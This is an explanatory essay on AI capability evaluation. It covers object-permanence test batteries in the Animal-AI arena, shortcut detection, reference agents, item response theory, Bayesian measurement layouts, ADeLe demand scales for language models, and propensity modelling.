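The battery for object permanence is named O-PIAAGETS after the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants come to understand objects. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* as larger and more valid than earlier benchmarks. It contains over 13,000 tasks in the Animal-AI arena, many modelled on experiments with animals and children. The 2024 study by Voudouris and colleagues used three of its layouts.

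The Grid and Cup tasks come from a set of tests for primates. In the Grid task, a reward drops into one of several holes. In the Cup task, the agent watches a reward fall into one of three walled areas and must choose one of three ramps to climb. Each ramp leads into an area but not out again, so the agent gets only one choice. The Chick task comes from an experiment on newly hatched chicks. A reward rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and goes behind a wall, while the software holds the agent still so that it cannot chase the reward.

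The Cup and Chick tasks have control versions that serve the same purpose as the shallow holes in the Grid task. In the Cup task, the walls become transparent or disappear, and in the Chick task, the reward stops where the agent can still see it.

The study also included 246 basic tasks (the paper prints 240, but its total and percentages fit 246). These involve the same objects in simpler combinations, such as a reward at the top of a ramp, a wall to walk around, or a red "death zone" to avoid. A control task can detect a problem, and a basic task can help locate its source. For example, an agent that fails the visible Cup task may be unable to climb ramps or may be choosing the wrong ramp. A task with a single ramp distinguishes these explanations.

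A test battery does not isolate a demand that always occurs with another one. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* describes a simulated agent that had object permanence in cup tasks but passed only 10% of the other hidden-object tasks. In the part of the battery the paper used, the cup tasks were the only hidden-object tasks without raised platforms. The team analysing the results, who did not know how the agent had been made, concluded that it lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The paper calls this a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it was, because no task in the set could have shown that it was wrong. A hidden-object task with neither cups nor platforms would have shown this.

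### Defeating shortcuts

Matched controls would not have caught Clever Hans, because he could have watched the questioner as easily on hard sums as on easy ones. To catch shortcuts, the evaluator has to list simple strategies that would pass the test without the ability being tested, then add tasks on which each strategy fails.

Voudouris and colleagues discuss two strategies for finding hidden rewards. An agent could go to where it last saw the reward and search from there, which works in the Cup and Grid tasks. In some Chick tasks, however, the lights go out while the reward is still equally far from both sides, so the place where the agent last saw it doesn't indicate which side to search. The agent has to use the direction in which the reward was rolling, or notice that only one side has a wall big enough to hide it.

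An agent that always goes behind the largest wall in sight would solve many Chick tasks, but not the Cup tasks, where all three walls are equally wide, or the Grid tasks, which have no walls.

| Strategy | Cup and Grid tasks | Chick tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Go to where the reward was last in view | Works | Fails when the lights go out early |
| Go behind the largest wall | Fails | Works on many |
| Keep track of the reward | Works | Works |

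Keeping track of the reward works on all three layouts, but neither shortcut does alone, so an agent that does well on all three is not relying on just one shortcut. It could still be combining them. For example, it might go to where it last saw the reward if there is a hiding place there, and otherwise go behind the largest wall. This agent would pass the Cup and Grid tasks and most Chick tasks. An evaluator could detect the combination using Chick tasks where the lights go out early and the walls on both sides are the same size, because only the direction of the roll then indicates where the reward went. An evaluator worried about this combination should report the score on those tasks separately, since an average over all Chick tasks would hide it.

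No evaluator can list every strategy, so passing such a battery rules out only the strategies that someone thought of and never proves that an agent has the ability. Pfungst had an advantage because he could watch the people Hans was watching. For software agents, the closest equivalent is to record their paths through the arena. Voudouris and colleagues did this but left the results for later work.

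### Reference agents

A pass rate of 20% might be good or bad, depending on what an agent without the ability would score. Voudouris and colleagues therefore gave the same tasks to agents whose abilities they already knew.

The simplest agents act at random. Three kinds walk some distance, turn by some angle and repeat, while two kinds pick one of nine actions and stick with it for a while. Each kind played all 4,202 tasks five times. Together they passed 3.27% of the hidden-target Grid tasks, well below the 8.3% that an agent would score by always dropping into one of 12 holes at random. Many random agents presumably never reached a hole in time. A chance level calculated on paper would therefore have been too high, making an agent that scored 6% look worse than chance when it was slightly better.

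The study also includes a rule-following agent, which approaches any reward it sees, turns away from death zones, and walks around walls. It has no memory of objects it has seen, so its results show how far an agent can get with perception and steering alone. It passed 98.54% of the basic tasks and 58.00% of the visible Grid tasks, but only 3.85% of the hidden ones. But it passed 48.57% of the hidden-target Chick tasks. These tasks have only two sides to search, so an agent that walks around walls will probably often come across the reward.

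Two of the trained agents passed 21.43% and 25.40% of the hidden-target Chick tasks, about half as many as the rule-following agent, which has no memory of objects. The random agents passed 3.08%. Both trained agents' leads over them were highly significant, so a comparison with random agents alone might have suggested that these two had some grasp of hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues had decided that good evidence of object permanence would require beating both the random agents and the rule-following one, so by that standard these scores are not evidence of it.

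The children were the opposite kind of reference agent, because by age four they certainly understand that hidden objects still exist. If they had failed the hidden-target tasks, the reason would probably have been a flaw in the battery. They passed most of these tasks on every layout, and their average across everything they played rose from 67.91% at age four to 85.96% at age seven.

Reference agents can also test the controls. Random agents take no notice of what is in view, so hiding the reward should make no difference to them. In fact, they passed the visible versions about twice as often as the hidden ones or more:

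| Layout | Visible target | Hidden target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 12.50% | 6.65% | 1.9 |
| Grid | 8.72% | 3.27% | 2.7 |
| Chick | 7.15% | 3.08% | 2.3 |

With 25 runs of every task, these gaps are too large to be chance, so the two versions must differ in something besides visibility. For example, an agent that enters the wrong shallow hole may be able to get out and try another, and some visible Cup tasks have no walls in the way. Part of any drop from visible to hidden targets is therefore unrelated to object permanence. As a rough correction, one can divide an agent's visible score by the ratio for that layout and check whether its hidden score is below the result.

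The Cup controls are also too difficult. Children passed only 47.22% of them and the rule-following agent only 41.76%, although both passed over 98% of the basic tasks. Something about the layout is hard even when the reward is in plain view, so a trained agent may fail the hidden-target version for the same reason. An evaluator who saw these results in a pilot study would redesign the task before using it further.

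### The prediction and the ten trained agents

Voudouris and colleagues predicted that the children would do well on everything and the trained agents only on the basic and control tasks.

They trained agents with two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, making actions that lead to reward more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns a model of its surroundings, which it uses to predict future states and rewards, so it might seem better suited to following a reward that has rolled out of sight. They trained five agents with each algorithm, one on each of five *curricula*, or sets of training tasks.

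| Agents | Training tasks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO 1, Dreamer 1 | All basic tasks | 2 million |
| PPO 2, Dreamer 2 | All basic tasks and 300 control tasks | 4 million |
| PPO 3, Dreamer 3 | All basic and all control tasks | 8 million |
| PPO 4, Dreamer 4 | All basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-target tasks | 6 million |
| PPO 5, Dreamer 5 | All basic and control tasks and 300 hidden-target tasks | 10 million |

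Every agent then played the same 4,202 tasks, which were 246 basic tasks, 2,126 controls and 1,830 tasks with a hidden target. These are the percentages that each agent passed, with the children's on their much smaller set:

| | Basic | Cup, visible | Grid, visible | Chick, visible | Cup, hidden | Grid, hidden | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 98.61 | 47.22 | 70.83 | 70.83 | 60.78 | 69.18 | 68.18 |
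| Rule-following | 98.54 | 41.76 | 58.00 | 68.38 | 11.46 | 3.85 | 48.57 |
| Random | 34.44 | 12.50 | 8.72 | 7.15 | 6.65 | 3.27 | 3.08 |
| PPO 1 | 75.20 | 5.43 | 28.33 | 11.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO 2 | 34.55 | 3.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO 3 | 37.40 | 6.48 | 36.67 | 12.45 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.59 |
| PPO 4 | 10.57 | 0.00 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 4.69 | 0.00 |
| PPO 5 | 5.28 | 0.00 | 4.58 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 0.00 |
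| Dreamer 1 | 80.49 | 4.17 | 44.17 | 12.86 | 2.12 | 3.65 | 6.73 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9.35 | 3.24 | 42.92 | 20.15 | 0.00 | 3.13 | 4.76 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.29 | 1.16 | 70.42 | 40.58 | 0.00 | 5.73 | 21.43 |
| Dreamer 4 | 10.98 | 6.48 | 20.83 | 26.62 | 7.01 | 5.73 | 25.40 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.76 | 0.00 | 9.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 0.00 |

The prediction about hidden targets was correct, since no trained agent passed more than about a quarter of any hidden-target layout. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did slightly better than the random agents on the hidden-target Grid tasks, but the differences were barely significant. The study compared ten agents with the random ones on seven kinds of task and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Of those 70 comparisons, three or four would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance.

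The prediction about basic and control tasks mostly failed. Only PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 beat the random agents on the basic tasks. The other eight performed at or below chance, although all had been trained on these same tasks. No trained agent beat the random agents on the visible Cup tasks.

### When the controls fail

An agent that cannot reach a reward in plain view will not reach a hidden one either, whatever it understands about objects. PPO 5 passed none of the Cup tasks, whether the target was hidden or visible, so its failures on the hidden ones do little to support the prediction. Voudouris and colleagues concluded that advances in deep reinforcement learning do not yet extend to object permanence, at least with the settings and curricula they used. For most of their agents, the results are equally compatible with a broader inability to do the tasks.

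Ten agents and three layouts give 30 pairs of visible and hidden scores. The agent did significantly better than the random agents on the visible targets in only 11 of these pairs, six on the Grid tasks and five on the Chick tasks. If the evaluator also requires an agent to pass at least half of the controls, only one pair is left, Dreamer 3 on the Grid task.

In all 11 pairs, the hidden score was lower than the visible one, as predicted. On the Grid tasks, all six agents' scores fell more steeply than the random agents' did. If Dreamer 3's score had fallen only by the random agents' ratio of 2.7, it would have dropped from 70.42% to about 26%, but it dropped to 5.73%. The Chick tasks provide much weaker evidence. The scores of three of the five agents (Dreamers 1, 3 and 4) fell no more steeply than the random agents' did, so something other than hiding the reward may have lowered them.

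Low control scores also reduce statistical power. Suppose that hiding the target halves an agent's pass rate. If the agent passes 70% of the tasks with the target visible, the one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the drop with about 22 tasks of each kind. If the agent passes 5% of them, the same chance of detection requires about 710 tasks of each kind.

The word "well" in the original prediction caused some of this trouble. Dreamer 3 passed 40.58% of the visible Chick tasks, far more than the random agents and far less than the rule-following one. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is doing well. An evaluator can avoid this disagreement by writing down two thresholds before the test. For example, the agent must pass at least half of the control tasks, and its score must then fall by at least 20 points when the target is hidden. An agent that meets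 both conditions supports the prediction, and an agent that meets only the first counts against it. If an agent fails the first, the result doesn't test the prediction, and the evaluator should report that instead of counting it as a success.

The children's control tasks were limited for a different reason. The children played only one visible Cup task and two each of the visible Grid and Chick tasks, all in a tutorial they could repeat as often as they liked. The hidden-target tasks always came afterwards, so practice may have raised the children's hidden scores and masked a small drop. Practice is unlikely to have masked a drop as large as Dreamer 3's. But showing that the children did exactly as well on hidden targets as on visible ones would require more control tasks, mixed in with the hidden ones.

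### Practice on the controls

Test and control tasks can stop being matched if an agent trains on only one set. Dreamer 3, the agent with the clearest result, had practised every control task but no hidden-target tasks. When its score dropped 65 points on the Grid task, the rewards were hidden, but the task was also new to it. An agent that had memorized routes might show the same pattern.

Dreamer 1 is better evidence, though its results are less dramatic. It trained only on the basic tasks, so both versions of the Grid task were new to it, yet its pass rate still fell from 44.17% to 3.65%. PPO 1 had the same curriculum and fell from 28.33% to zero. Dreamer 4 had trained on some hidden-target tasks and still passed only 5.73% of those in the Grid layout, so unfamiliarity with hidden rewards probably doesn't fully explain the results either.

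Readers can make these comparisons only because Voudouris and colleagues published their curricula. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced an earlier set of tests in the same arena, which the organizers kept secret during a competition. It asked that, once the tests were public, users disclose how they had trained their agents. Otherwise nobody could tell how much of an agent's success came from a general ability to find food and how much came from training for those particular tests.

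### Five curricula, one agent each

Depending on the curriculum, Dreamer agents passed between 9.35% and 80.49% of the basic tasks, and PPO agents passed between 5.28% and 75.20%. The best agent of each type was the one with the least training.

The study cannot establish that the extra tasks caused the damage, because the agents with more kinds of task also trained for longer. The step counts fit a rule of two million steps for each batch of tasks, with all the controls counting as three batches. Under that rule, adding tasks also added steps. The agents may have forgotten the basic tasks while they learned the harder ones, but long training might have harmed them even if they had trained only on the basic tasks.

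Luck is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning agents start from random settings and learn from partly random experience, so two agents trained on the same curriculum can behave differently. Voudouris and colleagues trained only one agent for each combination of algorithm and curriculum, so it is unknown whether a second Dreamer 2 would also have passed 9.35% of the basic tasks or closer to 80%. To separate the three explanations, an evaluator would have to train several agents on each curriculum and vary the number of steps independently of the tasks.

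This matters much less for a directional prediction about hidden and visible targets, since both scores come from the same agent. All five Dreamer agents did worse on the Grid task when the reward was hidden, whatever their training, but the drop ranged from 9 points for Dreamer 5 to 65 for Dreamer 3. Someone who had studied only Dreamer 3 could have correctly predicted the direction for the other four, but would have overestimated each drop by at least 24 points.

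## Predicting one system's score on new tasks

Dreamer 3's results did not reliably predict how far the other Dreamer agents' scores would drop, so an evaluator can better predict an agent's numerical score by starting from that agent's own results. The evaluator usually begins by labeling every task with its *task demands*, the amount of each capability the task requires. The evaluator then estimates the agent's *capability profile*, its levels of those capabilities on the same scales, from its passes and failures on some of the tasks. Finally, a linking function gives a probability of success on each new task, and the average of these is the predicted pass rate.

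The earlier linking function for the Grid task gave the agent the same chance of steering correctly every time. With labelled demands, that chance can fall as the reward gets further away.

### Item response theory

Exam designers do something similar with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models in which an item is a single question. A common version is

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

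Here θ is the test taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The *logistic function* σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero, so a test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. A test taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of passing if the discrimination is 1 and a 95% chance if it is 3.

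Analysts estimate all of these quantities together from a table of which test takers passed which items. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the probabilities, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, and they usually use the average ability of the test takers. That works for schoolchildren, whose average ability changes little from year to year, but AI developers keep releasing stronger systems. A model that was above the average of its competitors in 2023 would, without changing, be far below the average of a pool that included the models of 2026. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* gives this dependence on the population as a reason to look for another method for AI.

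A more basic obstacle to predicting scores is that a new item has no estimated difficulty until somebody has tried it. The linear logistic test model, a variant of item response theory, avoids this by calculating an item's difficulty from its features. The methods below rely on the same idea.

### Measurement layouts

The triangulation paper takes the demands from the tasks themselves. For navigation, the demand is the distance to the reward, so an agent's navigation ability is also a distance. An agent with an ability of 20 metres reaches nearly all rewards much closer than that, half of those 20 metres away, and hardly any much further away. The ability estimate comes only from the agent's own results, so testing other agents cannot change it.

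The paper's model, called a *measurement layout*, is a diagram that connects task features and capabilities to the parts of the task they affect, with a linking function for each connection. The basic linking function is σ(capability − demand), where capability − demand is the *margin*.

If a task requires several capabilities, the analyst has to decide whether one can make up for another. The layout multiplies the probabilities for vision and navigation because an agent that sees perfectly but cannot move never reaches the reward. For capabilities that can replace each other, an analyst would instead add the margins between the agent's ability and each demand. If an agent's ability exceeds one demand by 4 and falls short of another by 3, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.982 × 0.047, or 5%, whereas adding the margins before applying the logistic function gives σ(1), or 73%.

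A layout can also include biases and noise. For example, an agent that tends to turn right gets a higher margin when the reward is on the right and a lower one when it is on the left. The noise level accounts for successes and failures that the labelled features don't explain.

### A prediction for 50 tasks

Suppose that an evaluator wants to predict how many of 50 new tasks an agent will pass. Every task requires navigation and memory, the agent's margin is 1 for navigation and 2 for memory, and there is no bias or noise. The chance of passing each task is

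σ(1) × σ(2) = 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644

so the evaluator should predict about 32 passes. Even if this probability is exactly right, chance will move the result. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.644 × 0.356), or 3.4 tasks, which gives a 95% range of roughly 26 to 39 passes. As a pass rate, that is 52% to 78%. A tolerance of 3 points would again require about 1,000 tasks.

The evaluator will not know the margins exactly either. For one real agent, the triangulation paper estimated a navigation ability of 2.50 with a standard deviation of 1.08. If the navigation margin in the example were equally uncertain, moving it one standard deviation down or up would change the predicted number of passes to 21 or 39. To reduce this error, the evaluator has to collect more results from the agent before making the prediction, because adding new tasks to the test does not reduce it.

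The choice of linking function adds a further error. If the agent's weakest ability alone determined its success, its chance would be 73.1% and the prediction would be about 37 passes, which is inside the range that chance allows around 32. An evaluator would need about 180 such tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that the multiplication rule was wrong. It is much cheaper to choose tasks on which the rules disagree more. If both demands equal the agent's abilities, both margins are zero, and multiplication gives 25% while the weakest-ability rule gives 50%. About 20 tasks are then enough. (To choose them, the evaluator first has to measure each ability on tasks that require little else.)

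### From results to a profile

To get the margins, the evaluator uses Bayes' theorem to infer capabilities from results. Suppose an agent's navigation and memory are each either strong or weak, with all four combinations equally likely at first. A strong ability gives an 88% chance of meeting a task's demand, and a weak one gives 12%.

The agent then fails a task that requires both abilities. The probability that its memory is weak rises from 50% to 63%, and the probability that its navigation is weak rises by the same amount. Next, it passes a task that requires only navigation. Weak navigation is now a less likely explanation for the failure, so the probability that its memory is weak rises to 75%, even though the second task did not test memory. The paper calls this inference *triangulation*. In real layouts, abilities can take any value within a range, so a sampling program draws thousands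 of possible profiles, favouring those that make the observed results more probable.

### 68 competition agents

The first application used 68 agents that people had entered in the Animal-AI Olympics, the competition for which the arena's first tests were built. The researchers knew nothing about how the agents worked. They chose 69 simple tasks in which an agent had to find and reach a reward, and used this layout:

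- chance of navigating successfully = σ(*N* − *d*(1 + *h*/2) + *s*)
- chance of seeing the reward = σ(*V* − *r*)

*N* and *V* are the agent's navigation and visual abilities, *d* is the distance to the reward, and *r* is larger for smaller rewards. *h* is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind, so a reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. The last term, *s*, is the effect of any preference for left or right. The layout multiplies the two chances and then adjusts the product for noise.

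Agents with similar scores could have very different abilities. The agent ocorcoll-AI passed 39% of the tasks and cocel passed 36%. On a scale up to 5.3, ocorcoll-AI's estimated navigation ability was 1.65 and cocel's was only 0.25. On a scale up to 1.9, ocorcoll-AI's estimated visual ability was 0.31 and cocel's was 1.07. These estimates are rough, with standard deviations of about half the estimate or more, because they are based on only 69 passes and failures.

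To test the layout's predictions, the researchers set aside a random 20% of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest and calculated its chance of passing each set-aside task. They did this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. They compared these predictions with using the agent's average pass rate as the prediction for every task.

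The layout did better than this for the half or so of the agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. The researchers point out that these agents' results leave the most to explain. The linking function is probably another reason for the difference. In the formula as printed, visual ability cannot exceed 1.9 and *r* cannot fall below zero, so the chance of seeing even the largest reward is at most σ(1.9), or 87%. The formula therefore cannot forecast the 99% pass rate of the competition's winner, whatever visual ability it assigns.

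### 30 agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the competition agents' real abilities, so the researchers could check the predictions but not the profiles. For the second application, one team therefore invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks from O-PIAAGETS, the object-permanence battery. Without knowing how the agents had been made, the other team built a layout with seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, and the ability to handle flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava.

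The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 overall and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. Ramp ability was the hardest to estimate, with typical errors of 0.38 overall and 0.27 for those 13 agents.

The layout then forecast the results on the 20% of tasks that the team had held out. Its average Brier score over the 30 agents was 0.127, against 0.178 for stating each agent's average pass rate. It did better for 21 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. A few of the agents show where the method gains and loses:

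| Agent's behaviour | Brier score, layout | Brier score, average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of those with it | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| Does better the larger the reward is | 0.176 | 0.242 |
| Does better when the reward is on the right | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Passes half of all tasks at random | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Passes every task | 0.022 | 0.000 |

For the agent that struggles with lava, a forecaster who knew exactly how it had been made would have expected a Brier score of about 0.07, so the layout's predictions were about as good as possible. For the agent that passes half of the tasks at random, the best possible forecast is 50% on every task.

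For the perfect agent, the layout's score is as bad as forecasting an 85% chance of success on every task. The paper attributes this to the starting assumptions, because Bayesian inference that begins by treating all ability levels as equally likely can never completely rule out failure. That is unlikely to be the main cause, since starting with all pass rates equally likely and then seeing about 1,750 passes in a row would give a forecast above 99.9%. The logistic functions are a likelier cause. In the layout as printed, memory ability is capped at 4.4 seconds and rewards stay hidden for up to 4 seconds, so the best possible memory gives only σ(0.4), or 60%, on the longest tasks. An evaluator can avoid this by extending the capability scale well past the hardest demand, or by estimating the curve's steepness, as item response theory does.

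### Good forecasts from a wrong profile

The layout's best Brier score, 0.012, was for an agent whose inferred profile was wrong. The agent could find hidden rewards only in cup tasks, but the second team attributed its other failures to platforms and a lack of object permanence. The forecasts were still accurate because the held-out tasks came from the same battery and paired hidden rewards with platforms in the same way. On a new cup task with a platform, the same explanation would have predicted failure, although the agent was built to pass.

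The two "fraudster" agents go to where they last saw the reward, which works on every task except some of the Chick tasks. Only 36 of the battery's tasks were Chick tasks with a hidden target, so these agents passed 99% and 94% of the tasks overall. The layout gave both the same level of object permanence as the perfect agent. An evaluator who used this profile to predict their results on only the Chick tasks where this strategy fails would forecast high scores for both, but one of them would pass none.

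The analyst's choice of linking function can also determine what a profile appears to show. In the layout, the demand for object permanence is the number of hiding places multiplied by the number of seconds the reward stays hidden, so six places for two seconds demand exactly as much as three places for four seconds. This assumption is convenient, but no theory of object permanence implies it. One invented agent understood that hidden objects persist but got confused when there were many places to search. Because the layout counted extra hiding places as a demand on object permanence, the team concluded that the agent was slightly weak in it.

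Accurate forecasts on randomly held-out tasks are therefore weak evidence that a profile is correct. They mainly show that the profile summarizes the agent's results on that battery. An evaluator who plans to use the profile outside the battery should hold out whole combinations of demands, such as every task with both cups and platforms, and check the forecasts on those.

### General scales for language models

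In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed demand scales for any task in text form, including exam questions, which distance and reward size do not describe. Their method, ADeLe, produces the "ability profile" that Cambridge Judge Business School described.

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven are for cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge such as natural science. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

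The last two scales cover other things that make an item harder. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared on the Internet or in textbooks. This matters because a model may have memorized a familiar item. *Volume* depends on how long a competent person would take to complete the item. Ten easy additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, require no more quantitative skill than one addition but give the model ten chances to make a mistake. In addition to the 18 scales, each item gets a figure for how hard it is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

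GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level with three sample items. Zhou and colleagues then gave the items to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on a scale, they plotted its success rate at each demand level and fitted a logistic curve. They included only items on which no other demand was at a higher level, so that failures were more likely to be due to the demand being measured. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

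Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural-science knowledge, estimated from roughly 3,800 items, of which it passed 62%. If someone copied the level 5 items hundreds of times, the model's pass rate would fall below 40%, but its curve and ability would stay the same. An ability above 5 is less certain because the battery has no separate levels there, so the curve has to extend beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues set the far end of the curve by assuming a success rate of zero at level 20.

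The abilities do not depend on which other models were tested, unlike those estimated by item response theory or *factor analysis*. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying factors that explain many scores. One such analysis of language models found three factors, while another found only one.

The profiles differed in ways that a single score would not show. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics. The reasoning models also did better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, which was less expected, though the battery has only about 300 items for the latter. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, demand levels also explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason, because some tests require only basic problem-solving and others require advanced logic and specialist knowledge.

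### Familiar items, new tasks and new benchmarks

In principle, one can predict whether a model will pass an item by comparing the model's abilities with the item's demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate *random forest* for each model. A random forest is a program that averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Here it uses an item's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will pass.

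They compared the demand-based forest with two predictors that use the text of the question instead: a random forest that works from numerical representations of the words, and a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. Training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it predicted. Training the demand-based forest took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, after GPT-4o had labelled the items.

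In the easiest of the three tests, the held-out items come from the same tasks as the training items. In the other two, the researchers hold out whole tasks or whole benchmarks. *Discrimination* is the probability that an item the model passed received a higher forecast than one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual pass rate among items with similar forecasts. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the better ones.

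| Held-out items | Measure | Demand labels | Word representations | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | Discrimination | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | Discrimination | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | Discrimination | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
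| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand labels are better calibrated than the trained language model but discriminate no better. They discriminate better on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks, where the word-based forest does slightly worse than chance. The demand labels thus did reasonably well at predicting results on unfamiliar tasks, which was not tested for the object-permanence layout.

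A calibration error of 0.022 on new tasks is a summary over many tasks, so a forecast that is 10 points too high on one task can offset one that is 10 points too low on another. It therefore does not show that an evaluator could predict a task's score to within about 2 points. Someone setting a tolerance would need to see the predicted and actual scores for each task, which the main results do not list.

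Forecasts can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. On new benchmarks, the forecasts for OpenAI's o1 had a calibration error of only 0.015, but their discrimination was 0.710, down from 0.853 on familiar tasks. Because o1 passed 84.3% of all items, a predictor that gave every item an 84.3% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between any of them. For GPT-4o, discrimination held up better, at 0.826, but the calibration error was larger, at 0.058.

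Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on unfamiliar items mainly to gaps in the battery. Its 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, have demands that hardly overlap with those of the others. When the researchers hold out such a benchmark, the forest has few similar items to learn from. The battery also has too few very hard items to show where the best models fail, and too few very easy ones for the weakest models. Faulty benchmark questions and mistakes by the automatic grader cause some of the remaining error.

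The lack of hard items has probably become a bigger problem since then, because all 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales from 5 to 10, which GPT-4o or a successor would apply only to items already labelled "5 or above".

### Labels written by a language model

The forecasts depend on labels from GPT-4o, which may misjudge what a question requires. As a check, five people labelled a sample of items independently and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale. A high correlation does not rule out a constant error, such as rating everything one level too high, but that would do little harm to the predictions because it would raise a model's measured ability and the demands of new tasks by the same amount. An error that affected only some benchmarks would do more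 harm, because the labels would then mean different things in the old tasks and the new ones.

A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4o labels as demanding whatever it finds hard. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and the demand-based forecasts discriminated best for it in all three tests. However, Llama-3.1-405B was close behind each time. The two predictors that did not use the labels also did best for GPT-4o on familiar items and on new tasks, so its results are probably just more regular than those of other models.

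The supplement to the published version, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), has further checks. They include tests with labels from DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, tests with perturbed labels, and a comparison with simpler labelling schemes, such as a single rating of general difficulty. If a single rating predicted equally well, the 18 scales would be hard to justify as a forecasting tool.

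Even if the labels are accurate, successful forecasts do not show that a model has 18 separate abilities. The random forest never uses the ability profile, so the profile could be wrong without affecting the forecasts. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted results about as well as the full set. Many of the scales are correlated in existing benchmarks, two pairs of them above 0.8. To show that two correlated scales measure distinct abilities, an evaluator would need one set of items that demands a lot of the first ability and little of the second, another set that does the reverse, and a model that does well on one set and badly on the other.

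### When more is not better

A system can also fail a task it is able to pass. For example, an agent might remember where a reward is but never move towards things it cannot see. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies *propensities* and extends the formula from item response theory to cover them.

More of a capability never hurts in these models, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose that a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best choice. A very cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. The item therefore has two limits, *l* and *u*, and a system is likely to succeed if its propensity θ lies between them:

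P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

The first logistic function approaches zero when the propensity is too low, and the second approaches zero when it is too high. If the upper limit is infinite, the second function equals 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one for a capability.

The constant *A* corrects the simple product, which is too low in the middle of the interval. In the example, the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1. With *a* = 1, a system in the middle would have a success probability of σ(2) × σ(2), or 78%, although its attitude to risk is ideal for the item. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues choose *A* so that the probability in the middle is 100%, and make the curve steeper for narrow intervals so that the probability at each limit stays near 50%. With these corrections, a system at either limit in this example succeeds 54% of the time, and one that is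 two units outside succeeds about 4% of the time.

The limits depend on how much the tendency hurts performance on the task. For example, a system that prefers red objects might have to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference is enough to make it choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but it would take a much stronger preference to make it choose the red pot over a blue one with $200. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each item from written scales that run from −3 to 3.

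Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, sociability, and the tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that models would rarely fail for lack of ability, and pushed models from six families in one direction or the other. They report that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted results better than either did alone.

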